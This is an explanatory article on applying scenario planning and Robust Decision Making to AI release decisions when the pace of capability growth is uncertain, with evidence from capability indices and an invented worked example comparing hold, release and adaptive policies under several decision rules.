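# Scenario planning for AI release decisions when the pace of capability growth is uncertain

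## The release decision and planning without reliable forecasts

Scenario planning for AI release decisions means testing a plan for releasing an AI model against many assumptions about the future instead of a single forecast. The most important assumption is usually the pace at which AI systems improve. A company that has finished training a model must decide who may use it, in what form and from what date, before anyone knows how capable competing systems will be in six months. A release policy is a rule that settles these questions, and a decision to withhold the model counts as one. Most methods for testing release policies come from military analysis, the oil industry and water management.

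### What a developer can choose, and what it can take back

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the common distinction between open and closed release a false dichotomy. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) set out six levels of access. They range from models that outsiders may not know exist to models whose code, training data and weights (the learned numbers needed to run the model) anyone can download. For a release decision, the practical question is how much of each option the developer can undo.

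| Release type | Who can use the model | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Nobody, apart from staff who test it | Everything except the lost time |
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Access, but not the work the model has already done |
| Pre-release | Selected defenders or partners, ahead of the public | Access, if the model stays on the developer's servers |
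| Staged release | A widening circle of users, or everyone but with smaller versions first | The stages still to come |
| Public hosted release | Anyone, through a website or a programming interface | Access, for one user or for all, but not the uses they have made of it |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy and enough hardware | Almost nothing |

The biggest change comes at the last row. While the weights are only on its own servers, a developer can watch for suspicious activity, limit the rate of requests, close an account or retire the model. Policy researchers call this structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces to the researcher Toby Shevlane. Solaiman notes that once outsiders have copies, misuse is hard to track and users can remove content filters. Restricting downloads to approved people helps only somewhat, because those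 people share files.

Staged release has a mixed record. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, and studied possible harms between stages. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion. It offered hosted access first and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. A staged release policy therefore has to allow for the chance that someone else will make the model public early.

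Internal use is a form of release that is easy to overlook. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers often use their most advanced systems inside the company first, and that outsiders know far less about how developers make that choice than about public launches.

A developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later, but an open release can seldom be reversed. This is a reason to wait, though its strength depends on what rivals do in the meantime. If a competitor publishes an equally strong model a month later, the developer has given up a month of benefits and prevented very little harm.

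### Why the growth rate matters

A growth parameter is a number that sets how fast AI capability rises, such as points per year on a capability index. It matters to the release decision first because it affects how long a developer's lead lasts. If a new model is *L* points ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival gains *g* points a year, the rival catches up in *L*/*g* years.

Some invented figures show how much the results of the same release policy for the same model can depend on *g*. Suppose the developer's lead is 6 points. A rival that gains 12 points a year catches up in six months, and one that gains 24 catches up in three. Suppose also that the new model is good at finding security flaws, and that the people who maintain the world's software need four months to fix the ones it finds. The developer gives the model to those defenders at once and keeps it from everyone else. At the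 slower rate, they finish two months before a rival has an equally capable model. At the faster rate, they finish a month after.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release decisions, gives some support to this view. In its model, a public release gives the newest system to both defender and attacker, while a pre-release leaves the attacker one generation behind. The welfare gain comes from that gap in capability, not from the level the two sides have reached. The value of a one-generation gap depends on how long a generation lasts, and therefore on the pace of capability growth.

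A developer planning a staged release also has to consider its own next model. Nine months was a workable timetable for GPT-2's staged release. If capabilities grow fast enough, a developer on that timetable will have a stronger model ready before the last stage, and its lessons from the early stages will be about a model that is no longer its most dangerous. If growth is slow, the developer is more likely to make the opposite mistake of holding a model back for months to give defenders time when they already had plenty.

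### Deep uncertainty

Risk, in the narrow sense, means not knowing what will happen but being able to put a probability on each outcome, as a car insurer can with decades of claims. Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put into it. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) also includes disagreement over how to value the outcomes. A release decision can easily involve all of these problems at once, since a security agency and an investor are unlikely to value a month's delay the same way even if they share a forecast.

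The people deciding on a release probably do not share a forecast of capability growth. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of when AI will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Differing definitions explain some of this, but people who use the same definitions still disagree substantially. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to build scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around. They observe that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is.

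Uncertainty about growth comes in two forms. Parameter uncertainty concerns the value of a number in an agreed model. Structural uncertainty, which is easier to overlook, concerns the form of the model itself. Suppose capability rose by 15 points last year. In one model, it rises by 15 points every year. In another, AI systems speed up AI research, so each year's gain is 50% larger than the one before. Both models fit last year's gain, but over three years, counting last year, the first gives 45 points and the second about 71. Changing the 15 to see whether the recommended policy changes, which is called a perturbation, is worth doing, but a study that does only this ignores the possibility that growth accelerates.

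If planners give every candidate growth model equal odds and average the forecasts, the result depends on how they count the models. With one steady and one accelerating model, acceleration gets a probability of one half. If they split the accelerating model into a mild and a strong version, that probability rises to two thirds, although they have learned nothing new.

In climate economics, the way analysts handle uncertainty about models can greatly change the policy they recommend. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 model structures from the published literature. They assigned probability distributions to the parameters within each structure, which they call shallow uncertainty, but no probabilities to the structures themselves. The policy they judged most robust stopped net emissions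 by 2050. The policy that did best on an equal-weighted average of the same models took nearly thirty years longer. They measured robustness by minimax regret, which selects the policy whose worst shortfall against the best available choice is smallest. The result depends heavily on extreme cases, so a reader who finds those cases far-fetched may reasonably prefer the average.

### Three families of method

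Scenario planning is the oldest response to the lack of reliable forecasts. A scenario is an internally consistent set of assumptions about the future, written as a story or as parameter values. In the classic form, a team writes a handful of contrasting stories, and managers ask how their plans would fare in each. The management magazine strategy+business traces the idea to Herman Kahn, who as a young analyst at RAND in the late 1940s began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova, 2023) reports that the oil company drew on Kahn's method for a long-term planning activity it set up in 1965, and ran its first scenario exercise in 1967.

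Shell made scenario planning famous. Pierre Wack, its leading scenario writer, claimed that scenarios from 1972 had allowed the company to foresee the oil price rise of 1973–74, and in the 1980s Peter Schwartz brought the technique into consulting through the Global Business Network. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on the company's scenario archive, questions this account and argues that Shell used the scenarios partly to influence others. The company circulated the first batch to policymakers in Britain and the United States to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. An AI company that publishes scenarios also has its own interests, and readers have reason to consider how those interests shape what it publishes.

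Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) observe in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* that the choice of a short list of scenarios can also look arbitrary or biased. Their alternative is Robust Decision Making (RDM), in which analysts run a computer model on hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions and look for the conditions in which a plan fails. Lempert and Popper trace RDM to work at RAND in the early 1990s.

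In the usual approach to analysis, which Lempert and colleagues call predict-then-act, experts first agree on a best estimate and then derive the best policy from it. When the estimate is contested, people either argue about the forecast and never reach the decision, or settle on a forecast and trust it too much. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that reliance on prediction can undermine trust in experts. RDM reverses the order by starting with the plan. Two executives who will never agree on how fast AI is improving may still agree that a given release policy fails if rivals gain more than 20 points a year, and can then discuss whether to accept that risk.

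Adaptive planning leaves part of a decision for later and states in advance which observations will change the plan, and how. Each observation is a signpost, a measurable quantity with a trigger value that sets off a planned change. RAND analysts used signposts in a planning method they developed for the US Army after the Cold War. Marchau and colleagues present later versions, including Dynamic Adaptive Planning and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, to which researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch water institute Deltares contributed much. For AI, Sarma and colleagues suggest revisiting any plan that assumes slow progress once AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own or have substantially automated more than half of AI research.

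A signpost must trigger early enough to leave time for a response. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, warns that if every party keeps its progress secret, the signal may arrive only when it is already time to react. Faster growth also shortens the time to respond. If a signpost is set 5 points below the level at which a model becomes dangerous, growth of 10 points a year leaves six months to respond, and growth of 30 points a year leaves two months.

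### The RDM cycle, with a water plan as the example

Lempert and colleagues illustrate RDM with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on a 75 percent increase in groundwater use and a 600 percent increase in recycled water, and did not account for climate change. Two years later, RAND helped the agency test the plan.

1. Frame the decision. Managers and local constituents discussed their goals, the options open to them and the main uncertainties. The agency counted the plan as failing wherever its total cost, shortages included, came out at least 20 percent above the best estimate.
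2. Run the plan over many cases. RAND built a computer model of the region's water supply and ran the plan through 200 combinations of assumptions about climate, the agency's ability to carry out the plan, and social and economic conditions.
3. Find the conditions of failure. The plan failed in 120 cases. A statistical search showed that three of the six uncertain quantities mattered, and only when they occurred together: rainfall at least 10 percent lower, at least 3 percent less of it seeping into the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate on imported water than the agency had expected.
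4. Compare the trade-offs. Adding every proposed improvement at the outset removed almost all the failures, but was the hardest option to carry out. Keeping the original near-term actions, checking the gap between projected supply and demand every five years and stepping in if it grew too wide cut the failures to about 30.
5. Revise the plan. The agency chose the adaptive version with extra recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which failed in 25 cases. Had that been too many, the cycle could have started again.

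The 120 failures are 60 percent of the sets of assumptions RAND tried, not a 60 percent chance of failure. They also come from a model, and RAND is describing its own method. Still, the third step is the most useful for a release decision because it turned a vague worry about the climate into a specific combination of conditions that the agency could watch for.

### How much of this anyone has applied to AI

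In a full RDM study of a model release, analysts would start with several policies, such as immediate hosted access, a two-month pre-release and indefinite internal use. They would test each policy under hundreds of combinations of the developer's capability growth, its rivals' capability growth, the speed of defenders and the chance of a leak, using more than one theory of how capabilities grow. Then they would identify the combinations in which each policy fails and revise the policies accordingly.

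Analysts have rarely, if ever, done this. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* reported no known examples of such modelling for AI governance. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds a related gap in the leading AI companies' safety policies. The policies have clear internal triggers, such as a capability threshold that halts deployment until safeguards are ready, but lack signposts outside the company and planned responses to them. Both writers want more work of this kind, which gives them a motive to stress its absence, though neither cites a counterexample.

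Existing studies of AI release use parts of the method, as do the companies in their own decisions. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) discusses decision rules for cases without probabilities, including minimax regret. *The Oracle's Gambit* comes closer to the second step of the cycle, using 150 draws of uncertain parameter values for each move from one model to its successor. Those draws test the recommended release under different values, but all within one game between a defender and an attacker. More draws would not reveal whether the game is wrong about how attackers obtain new capabilities.

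## How fast capability is growing and how far estimates disagree

A planner first has to choose which rates of AI progress to test a release policy against. The best-known public index has been rising by about 14 points a year. There is good evidence that at least one leading developer has recently been progressing about twice as fast as before. Forecasters disagree about whether that pace will hold, rise or fall.

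### The capability index

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. The index launched with nearly 40 benchmarks. A single benchmark can no longer measure progress once models answer almost everything correctly, but Epoch can keep adding harder tests to the index.

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to 13 models that each held the top score on release between September 2024 and June 2026. The line starts with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and rises by 14 points a year. A separate line for models without that ability rises by only 6. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the speedup to April 2024 and found growth of about 8 points a year before it and about 15 after. The two analyses nearly agree on the recent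 pace but differ more on the older one, partly because they divide the models differently.

The latest scores are above the trend line. According to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the US company Anthropic, scored 174. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record. The trend line gives about 168 for mid-November, so models reached 174 about five months ahead of the trend.

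A score of 174 does not yet prove that the trend is faster, because it lies right at the upper edge of Epoch AI's 90 percent prediction interval for the date. Drawing a line between recent records doesn't help much either. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and a rise from there to 174 in five months is about 28 points a year. But the June score has its own 90 percent interval, from 159.3 to 165.8, and the rate is 35 points a year if measured from the low end or 20 if measured from the high end.

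The index also omits information that matters to a release decision. Because it is an average, a model's score can rise only slightly even if the model becomes much better at finding security flaws. A point on the scale doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of harm. The frontier line tracks whichever company is ahead at the time, but individual developers improve at different rates. In Epoch AI's data, the best score of the Chinese lab Moonshot rose by nearly 17 points in the year to July 2026, while Google's rose by about 11 points in the 14 months to August. A release plan therefore needs separate growth rates for the developer and each important rival.

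### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR originally found that this horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Featured Research* describes a follow-up that found generally similar rates on nine other benchmarks, in fields such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving.

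A steady rise of 14 points a year on the ECI can describe the same progress as a time horizon, measured in task length, that keeps doubling. When Epoch AI compared the two, it took the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns regular doubling into a roughly straight line.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that in late 2025 METR estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes. By May 2026, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gave a figure of roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The two models came out less than five months apart, so at face value the time horizon was doubling in under three months.

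However, the scores are unreliable if taken at face value. The upper limit of the estimate for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, higher than the later model's score, and METR calls measurements around 16 hours noisy. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox explains that longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and check, and that the strongest models were already close to the limit of what METR could measure. The time horizon is therefore a good record of progress up to early 2026, but it can't reliably show whether progress has sped up since.

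Time horizon estimates also depend on the required success rate. The time horizon of Opus 4.5 fell to 27 minutes when the required rate was 80 percent instead of 50. The relevant rate depends on the use. A model that succeeds half the time may be good enough for an attacker who can try again after each failure, but it may not be for a hospital that needs a security fix to work the first time.

### METR's study of Anthropic

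Public scores leave out the models that companies keep in-house. The best evidence from inside a developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the design. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to build a model), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

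METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

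Estimates differ partly because some include unreleased models. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its own estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not yet launched. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A developer can see its own acceleration months before the public can, but it sees its rivals' acceleration only when they release something.

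Whether the speedup will last depends partly on its cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though it was very uncertain about this figure. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. People still ran the research, mostly with AI as an assistant.

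Staff gave much higher figures for their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the strongest internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR reasonably treated these answers as very weak evidence. METR (2026) cites an early 2025 study in which people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. Even accurate answers would not show how much faster research is moving, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

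### What Anthropic left out of the public report

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) complains that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. Brinsa also points to an earlier gap between what Anthropic published and what it knew. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

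The difference between "not yet 2" and 1.97 is tiny, but it can determine whether a company thinks it has reached one of its own limits. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

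Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. thezvi, who praised Anthropic for allowing the study, suggested that Congress should see the full report.

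McCandlish gives a reasonable argument for keeping some details secret, but that secrecy leaves outsiders with little evidence besides METR's judgement. The missing evidence mostly widens the range of estimates, without making a lower estimate more likely than a higher one. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the most serious loss for a planner because bottlenecks largely determine how the growth rate will change.

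### Steady, accelerating or slowing growth

METR's result compares one period with another, so it does not show whether Anthropic has stepped up to a new steady rate, is in the early part of a continuing acceleration, or is in a burst that will fade.

The case for continuing acceleration rests on AI's growing role in AI research. For this feedback to sustain itself, each improvement in AI has to add enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. In July 2026, METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a paper that models whether the feedback could be that strong. METR's study of Anthropic found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. But METR was not confident in this finding, and its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

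Progress could slow because AI research needs chips as well as researchers. If a company has ten times as many automated researchers but the same number of chips, the researchers will spend much of their time waiting for experiments. A new training method can also raise the growth rate for a while, but once it takes up much of the computing budget, the compute spent on it can grow only as fast as the budget does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raises a similar possibility about Claude Mythos Preview, whose jump in ability might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not keep repeating. METR's later finding about compute weakens this explanation for Anthropic's progress over the year as a whole, but it does not rule out a later shortage of chips.

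The choice of growth curve changes the timetable a good deal. A 28-point rise in capability would take 24 months at a steady 14 points a year, but 12 months at twice that rate.

Now let the yearly rate start at 14 and rise continuously by 50 percent a year. After *t* years the rate is 14 × 1.5^*t*. Adding up the progress made along the way gives a total gain of

14 × (1.5^*t* − 1) / ln 1.5,

where ln 1.5, the natural logarithm of 1.5, is about 0.405. Setting this equal to 28 gives 1.5^*t* ≈ 1.811, so *t* is about 1.46 years, or 17.6 months. The table adds a case in which the rate falls by 25 percent a year, a figure invented for illustration.

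| Growth model | Months to gain 28 points | Months to gain 56 points |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, 14 points a year | 24 | 48 |
| Steady, 28 points a year | 12 | 24 |
| Starts at 14 a year, rises by 50% a year | 17.6 | 28.5 |
| Starts at 14 a year, falls by 25% a year | 35.7 | Never (levels off at about 49 points) |

The accelerating projection stays below the steady projection of 28 points a year for about 37 months, then overtakes it, and the gap widens quickly. Testing a plan only against a higher steady rate is therefore hard enough for the next AI model or two, but too easy for later ones.

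The acceleration would also be hard to notice early. Under the accelerating model, scores rise about 17.3 points in the first year, only 3.3 more than under steady growth. Record-setting models scatter around Epoch AI's line by about that much, so a developer's scores could still fit a straight line reasonably well after a year of acceleration.

### Forecasts that moved by years

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely year, though its members' median dates were somewhat later. Around the end of 2025, the group used a new model to update its forecast and moved its date for the full automation of coding to the early 2030s. It then moved the date earlier during 2026. Other people can also use the model to test policies.

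These forecasters are careful, publish their reasoning, and are right to change their forecasts when the evidence changes. But a company that had built a multi-year release schedule around any of these dates would have had to rebuild it within two years, possibly twice. Shorter-term forecasts have missed as well. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

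In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, while Benjamin Todd has extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures to near-full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027. The dates differ partly because automating one company's research is a much smaller task than automating all work. Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. A company that agrees with him about the most likely future still has reason to check how its release policy would work in such an explosion.

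### A range to test against

On this evidence, a planner could reasonably test steady rates from about 6 to about 42 points a year. The low end is the pace of models without reasoning, and would apply if the gains from recent training methods ran out. The high end is three times the current public trend, based on the highest figure that METR said would not surprise it. In between, 14 is the public trend, 20 corresponds roughly to METR's estimate for all developers, and 28 to its central estimate for Anthropic. A 28-point gain would take 56 months at the lowest rate and 8 months at the highest.

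The upper figures are rough because METR measured its multiples against Anthropic's earlier pace, on Anthropic's version of the index, and Epoch AI's 14 points a year already includes some of the faster period. So 42 points a year is a stress test, not a forecast. Someone who doubts METR's redacted evidence could reasonably give that figure less weight, but dropping it would be harder to justify while the bottleneck analysis remains secret.

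A band around the existing trend would be much narrower. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for January 1, 2027 runs from about 166 to 176. It allows for noisy scores and for models that land above or below the trend line, but it assumes that the trend continues. In the same data, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 broke from the earlier trend in mid-December 2024. It scored 142.7, above the 139.2 upper end of the 90 percent interval around Epoch AI's line for models without reasoning.

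The tests should therefore include accelerating and slowing growth as well as steady rates. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, did this with its four futures for AI. A staged release may be most dangerous when the developer's progress looks ordinary but a rival's unreleased models are improving twice as fast as publicly released ones.

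## A worked example: four release policies and four growth rates

In this example, the release policy that looks best depends on both the growth rate and the decision rule. The numbers are invented, so a lab would need a model calibrated to a real release before acting on results like these.

A lab has trained a model that is good at finding security flaws and leads its rivals by 6 capability points. The lab immediately gives the model to the people who maintain important software, and these defenders need six months to patch the flaws. It must still decide how long to keep the model from the public. Rivals gain 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 points a month, so they match the model after 12, 6, 3 or 1.5 months. These rates equal 6 to 48 points a year, which goes slightly beyond the 6 to 42 that evidence on recent progress makes worth testing.

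The lab is considering four policies. It can release the model to the public now, hold it for three months, or hold it for six. It can also adopt an adaptive policy, releasing the model after six months or one month after a rival matches it, whichever comes first. The lab needs that month to notice the rival's progress and act.

### What each policy costs

Let *W* be the number of months for which the lab holds the model, τ the number of months before a rival matches it, and *a* the smaller of the two. Attackers get a model this strong when the lab releases its own or when a rival catches up, whichever happens sooner, so *a* is the defenders' head start. The lab's loss is

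(6 − *a*)² + 2*a* + 6(*W* − *a*).

The term (6 − *a*)² is the damage from attacks. It is 0 if defenders get their full six months, 9 if they get three, and 36 if they get none. The term 2*a* is the ordinary harm from delay, such as lost revenue and users who go without the model. The last term adds 6 for every month that the lab holds the model after a rival has caught up. Delay does more harm by then because customers can go to the rival, and waiting no longer protects anyone.

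Under the 6-month hold, rivals who gain 2 points a month catch up after three months. Defenders then have three months less than they need, so attack damage is 9. The first three months of delay add 6 at the ordinary rate, and the next three add 18 at the higher rate, for a total of 33.

| Policy | 0.5 points a month | 1 point a month | 2 points a month | 4 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
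| Hold 3 months | 15 | 15 | 15 | 32.25 |
| Hold 6 months | 12 | 12 | 33 | 50.25 |
| Adaptive | 12 | 12 | 21 | 29.25 |

Releasing now does badly partly because of the scoring weights. Immediate release would beat a 3-month hold against slow rivals only if ordinary delay were weighted at more than 9 a month instead of 2. Putting attack damage and lost revenue on one scale is also a form of cost-benefit analysis, which Ziosi and colleagues consider poorly suited to safety-critical decisions because some harms are hard to quantify.

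### Four decision rules

The lab can reject immediate release and the 6-month hold before it chooses a decision rule, because both are weakly dominated. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls an option weakly dominated if some other option does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. The 3-month hold does better than immediate release at every growth rate. The adaptive policy does as well as the 6-month hold against slow rivals and better against fast ones. Decision theorists agree on rejecting dominated options but disagree about how to choose among the rest, which here are the 3-month hold and the adaptive policy.

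**Expected loss** is the average loss, with each growth rate weighted by its probability. If the three slower rates are equally likely and the 4-point rate is impossible, both policies have an expected loss of 15. If all four rates are equally likely, the adaptive policy's expected loss is slightly lower, at 18.6 compared with 19.3.

**Worst-case loss** requires no probabilities. The lab finds the largest loss each policy can produce and picks the policy with the smallest one. Across the three slower growth rates, that is the 3-month hold, with a worst case of 15 against 21 for the adaptive policy. When the 4-point rate is added, the adaptive policy does better than the hold, with a worst case of 29.25 against 32.25.

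**Minimax regret** also requires no probabilities, but it compares each policy with the best one at the same growth rate. When rivals gain 1 point a month, the lowest loss is 12, so the 3-month hold has a regret of 3. Across the four rates, its regrets are 3, 3, 0 and 3, and the adaptive policy's are 0, 0, 6 and 0. The 3-month hold has the smaller maximum regret, 3 against 6, with or without the 4-point rate.

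**Satisficing** means accepting any result that meets a set standard. When there are many possible futures, it favours the policy that meets the standard in the largest number of them. If the lab will tolerate a loss of up to 20, the 3-month hold passes at three of the four growth rates and the adaptive policy passes at two. The adaptive policy narrowly fails at a third rate, where its loss is 21. If the lab will tolerate a loss of up to 30, the adaptive policy passes at all four rates, while the 3-month hold still fails at the highest.

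| Decision rule | Choice on the three slower rates | Choice on all four rates |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, equal probabilities | Tie between 3-month hold and adaptive | Adaptive |
| Worst-case loss | 3-month hold | Adaptive |
| Minimax regret | 3-month hold | 3-month hold |
| Satisficing, loss of 20 or less | 3-month hold | 3-month hold |

The worst-case choice changes for a rather poor reason. At 4 points a month every policy does badly, and the adaptive policy's loss is only 3 lower than that of the 3-month hold. In exchange, the lab accepts a loss that is 6 higher if rivals gain 2 points a month. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, criticise worst-case rules because a disaster that hurts every option can decide the choice even when the choice makes little difference to the disaster. The statistician Leonard Savage made a related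 complaint in 1951. According to Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, Savage called the rule "ultra-pessimistic" and warned that it could lead people to act as if ignorant however much evidence they gathered. In the example, evidence that makes the 4-point rate very unlikely doesn't affect the worst-case choice until it rules that rate out.

The adaptive policy also depends on a quick response. If the lab takes two months instead of one to act on a rival's catch-up, the policy's losses at the two faster growth rates rise to 27 and 35.25, and the 3-month hold is again the best choice under the worst-case rule. The two policies tie at a response time of a month and a half, so a board that meets once a quarter would be too slow.

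Manski shows that when a health planner doesn't know which of two treatments is better, the planner can minimize maximum regret by giving some patients one treatment and the rest the other, which limits the harm from either mistake. A lab can't hedge as well by releasing a model to half the public, because attackers in that half could still misuse it.

### Finding the conditions in which a policy fails

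Four growth rates are too few to show exactly where a policy stops working. In Robust Decision Making (RDM), finding the conditions under which a policy fails is the step called scenario discovery. The model here is simple enough that algebra can be used to find them. A policy counts as failing when its loss exceeds 20.

For the 6-month hold, suppose rivals catch up after τ months, with τ below 6. The loss is (6 − τ)² + 2τ + 6(6 − τ), which reaches 20 when τ is about 4.54 months. Rivals that must gain 6 points catch up in that time if they gain about 1.32 points a month. The same calculation gives 2.38 points a month for the 3-month hold and 1.84 for the adaptive policy.

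The best public models have been gaining 14 points a year, or about 1.17 a month. The next table compares the policies at one, two and three times that pace.

| Policy | Fails above (points a year) | Loss at 14 a year | Loss at 28 a year | Loss at 42 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 6 months | 15.9 | 16.2 | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| Adaptive | 22.0 | 16.2 | 22.9 | 27.8 |
| Hold 3 months | 28.5 | 15.0 | 19.5 | 29.5 |

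A lab that plans around the public trend would find all three policies acceptable. If rivals improve at twice the trend, which is roughly METR's central estimate for Anthropic, only the 3-month hold is acceptable, and only by half a point of loss. At three times the trend, none of the policies is acceptable. When growth exceeds 36 points a year, no release date keeps the loss to 20, not even the day a rival catches up. The lab could then meet that limit only by helping defenders patch faster or by starting with a bigger lead.

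The 6-month hold has a thin margin even if growth stays on trend. Whether it fails depends on the ratio of the lead to the growth rate, so an error in the lead matters as much as an error in the growth rate. If the true lead is 5 points instead of 6, the hold fails above 13.2 points a year, which is below the trend. Errors of that size are common in Epoch AI's scores.

Acceleration matters much less here than the current growth rate because it has little time to build up over half a year. Suppose rivals start at 14 points a year and their pace rises by 50 percent a year. They make up 6 points in 4.7 months, compared with 5.1 months at a steady pace, and the loss from the 6-month hold rises from 16.2 to 18.6.

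When there are many uncertain inputs, analysts use a search algorithm instead of algebra. A widely used one, the Patient Rule Induction Method, looks for boxes, which are ranges of a few inputs within which most cases are failures. A good box covers most of the failures, contains few successes and restricts few inputs, but these aims conflict. For the 3-month hold, the box where rivals gain more than 2.4 points a month and the lead is below 6 points contains only failures. But the policy also fails with a 9-point lead over rivals who gain 4 points a month, which this box excludes. A wider box would include that case, but also some successes.

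### The case for using probabilities

A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, would object that most of this avoids the obvious step, which is to estimate how likely each growth rate is and choose the policy with the lowest expected loss. *Tough enough?*, a philosophical study of RDM (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), cites John Broome's advice on climate policy as an example of this view. Broome accepts that the evidence doesn't determine the probabilities, but advises planners to use their best guesses and maximise expected value anyway.

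A formal argument supports that advice. Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions, or axioms, must act as if maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. Anderson and Zachary conclude that a rule with no implied probabilities will sometimes violate a condition that looks reasonable. People dispute the axioms, which weakens the argument. Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg questioned them within a decade or so, and Jörg Stoye has since given eight different axioms that together lead to minimax regret.

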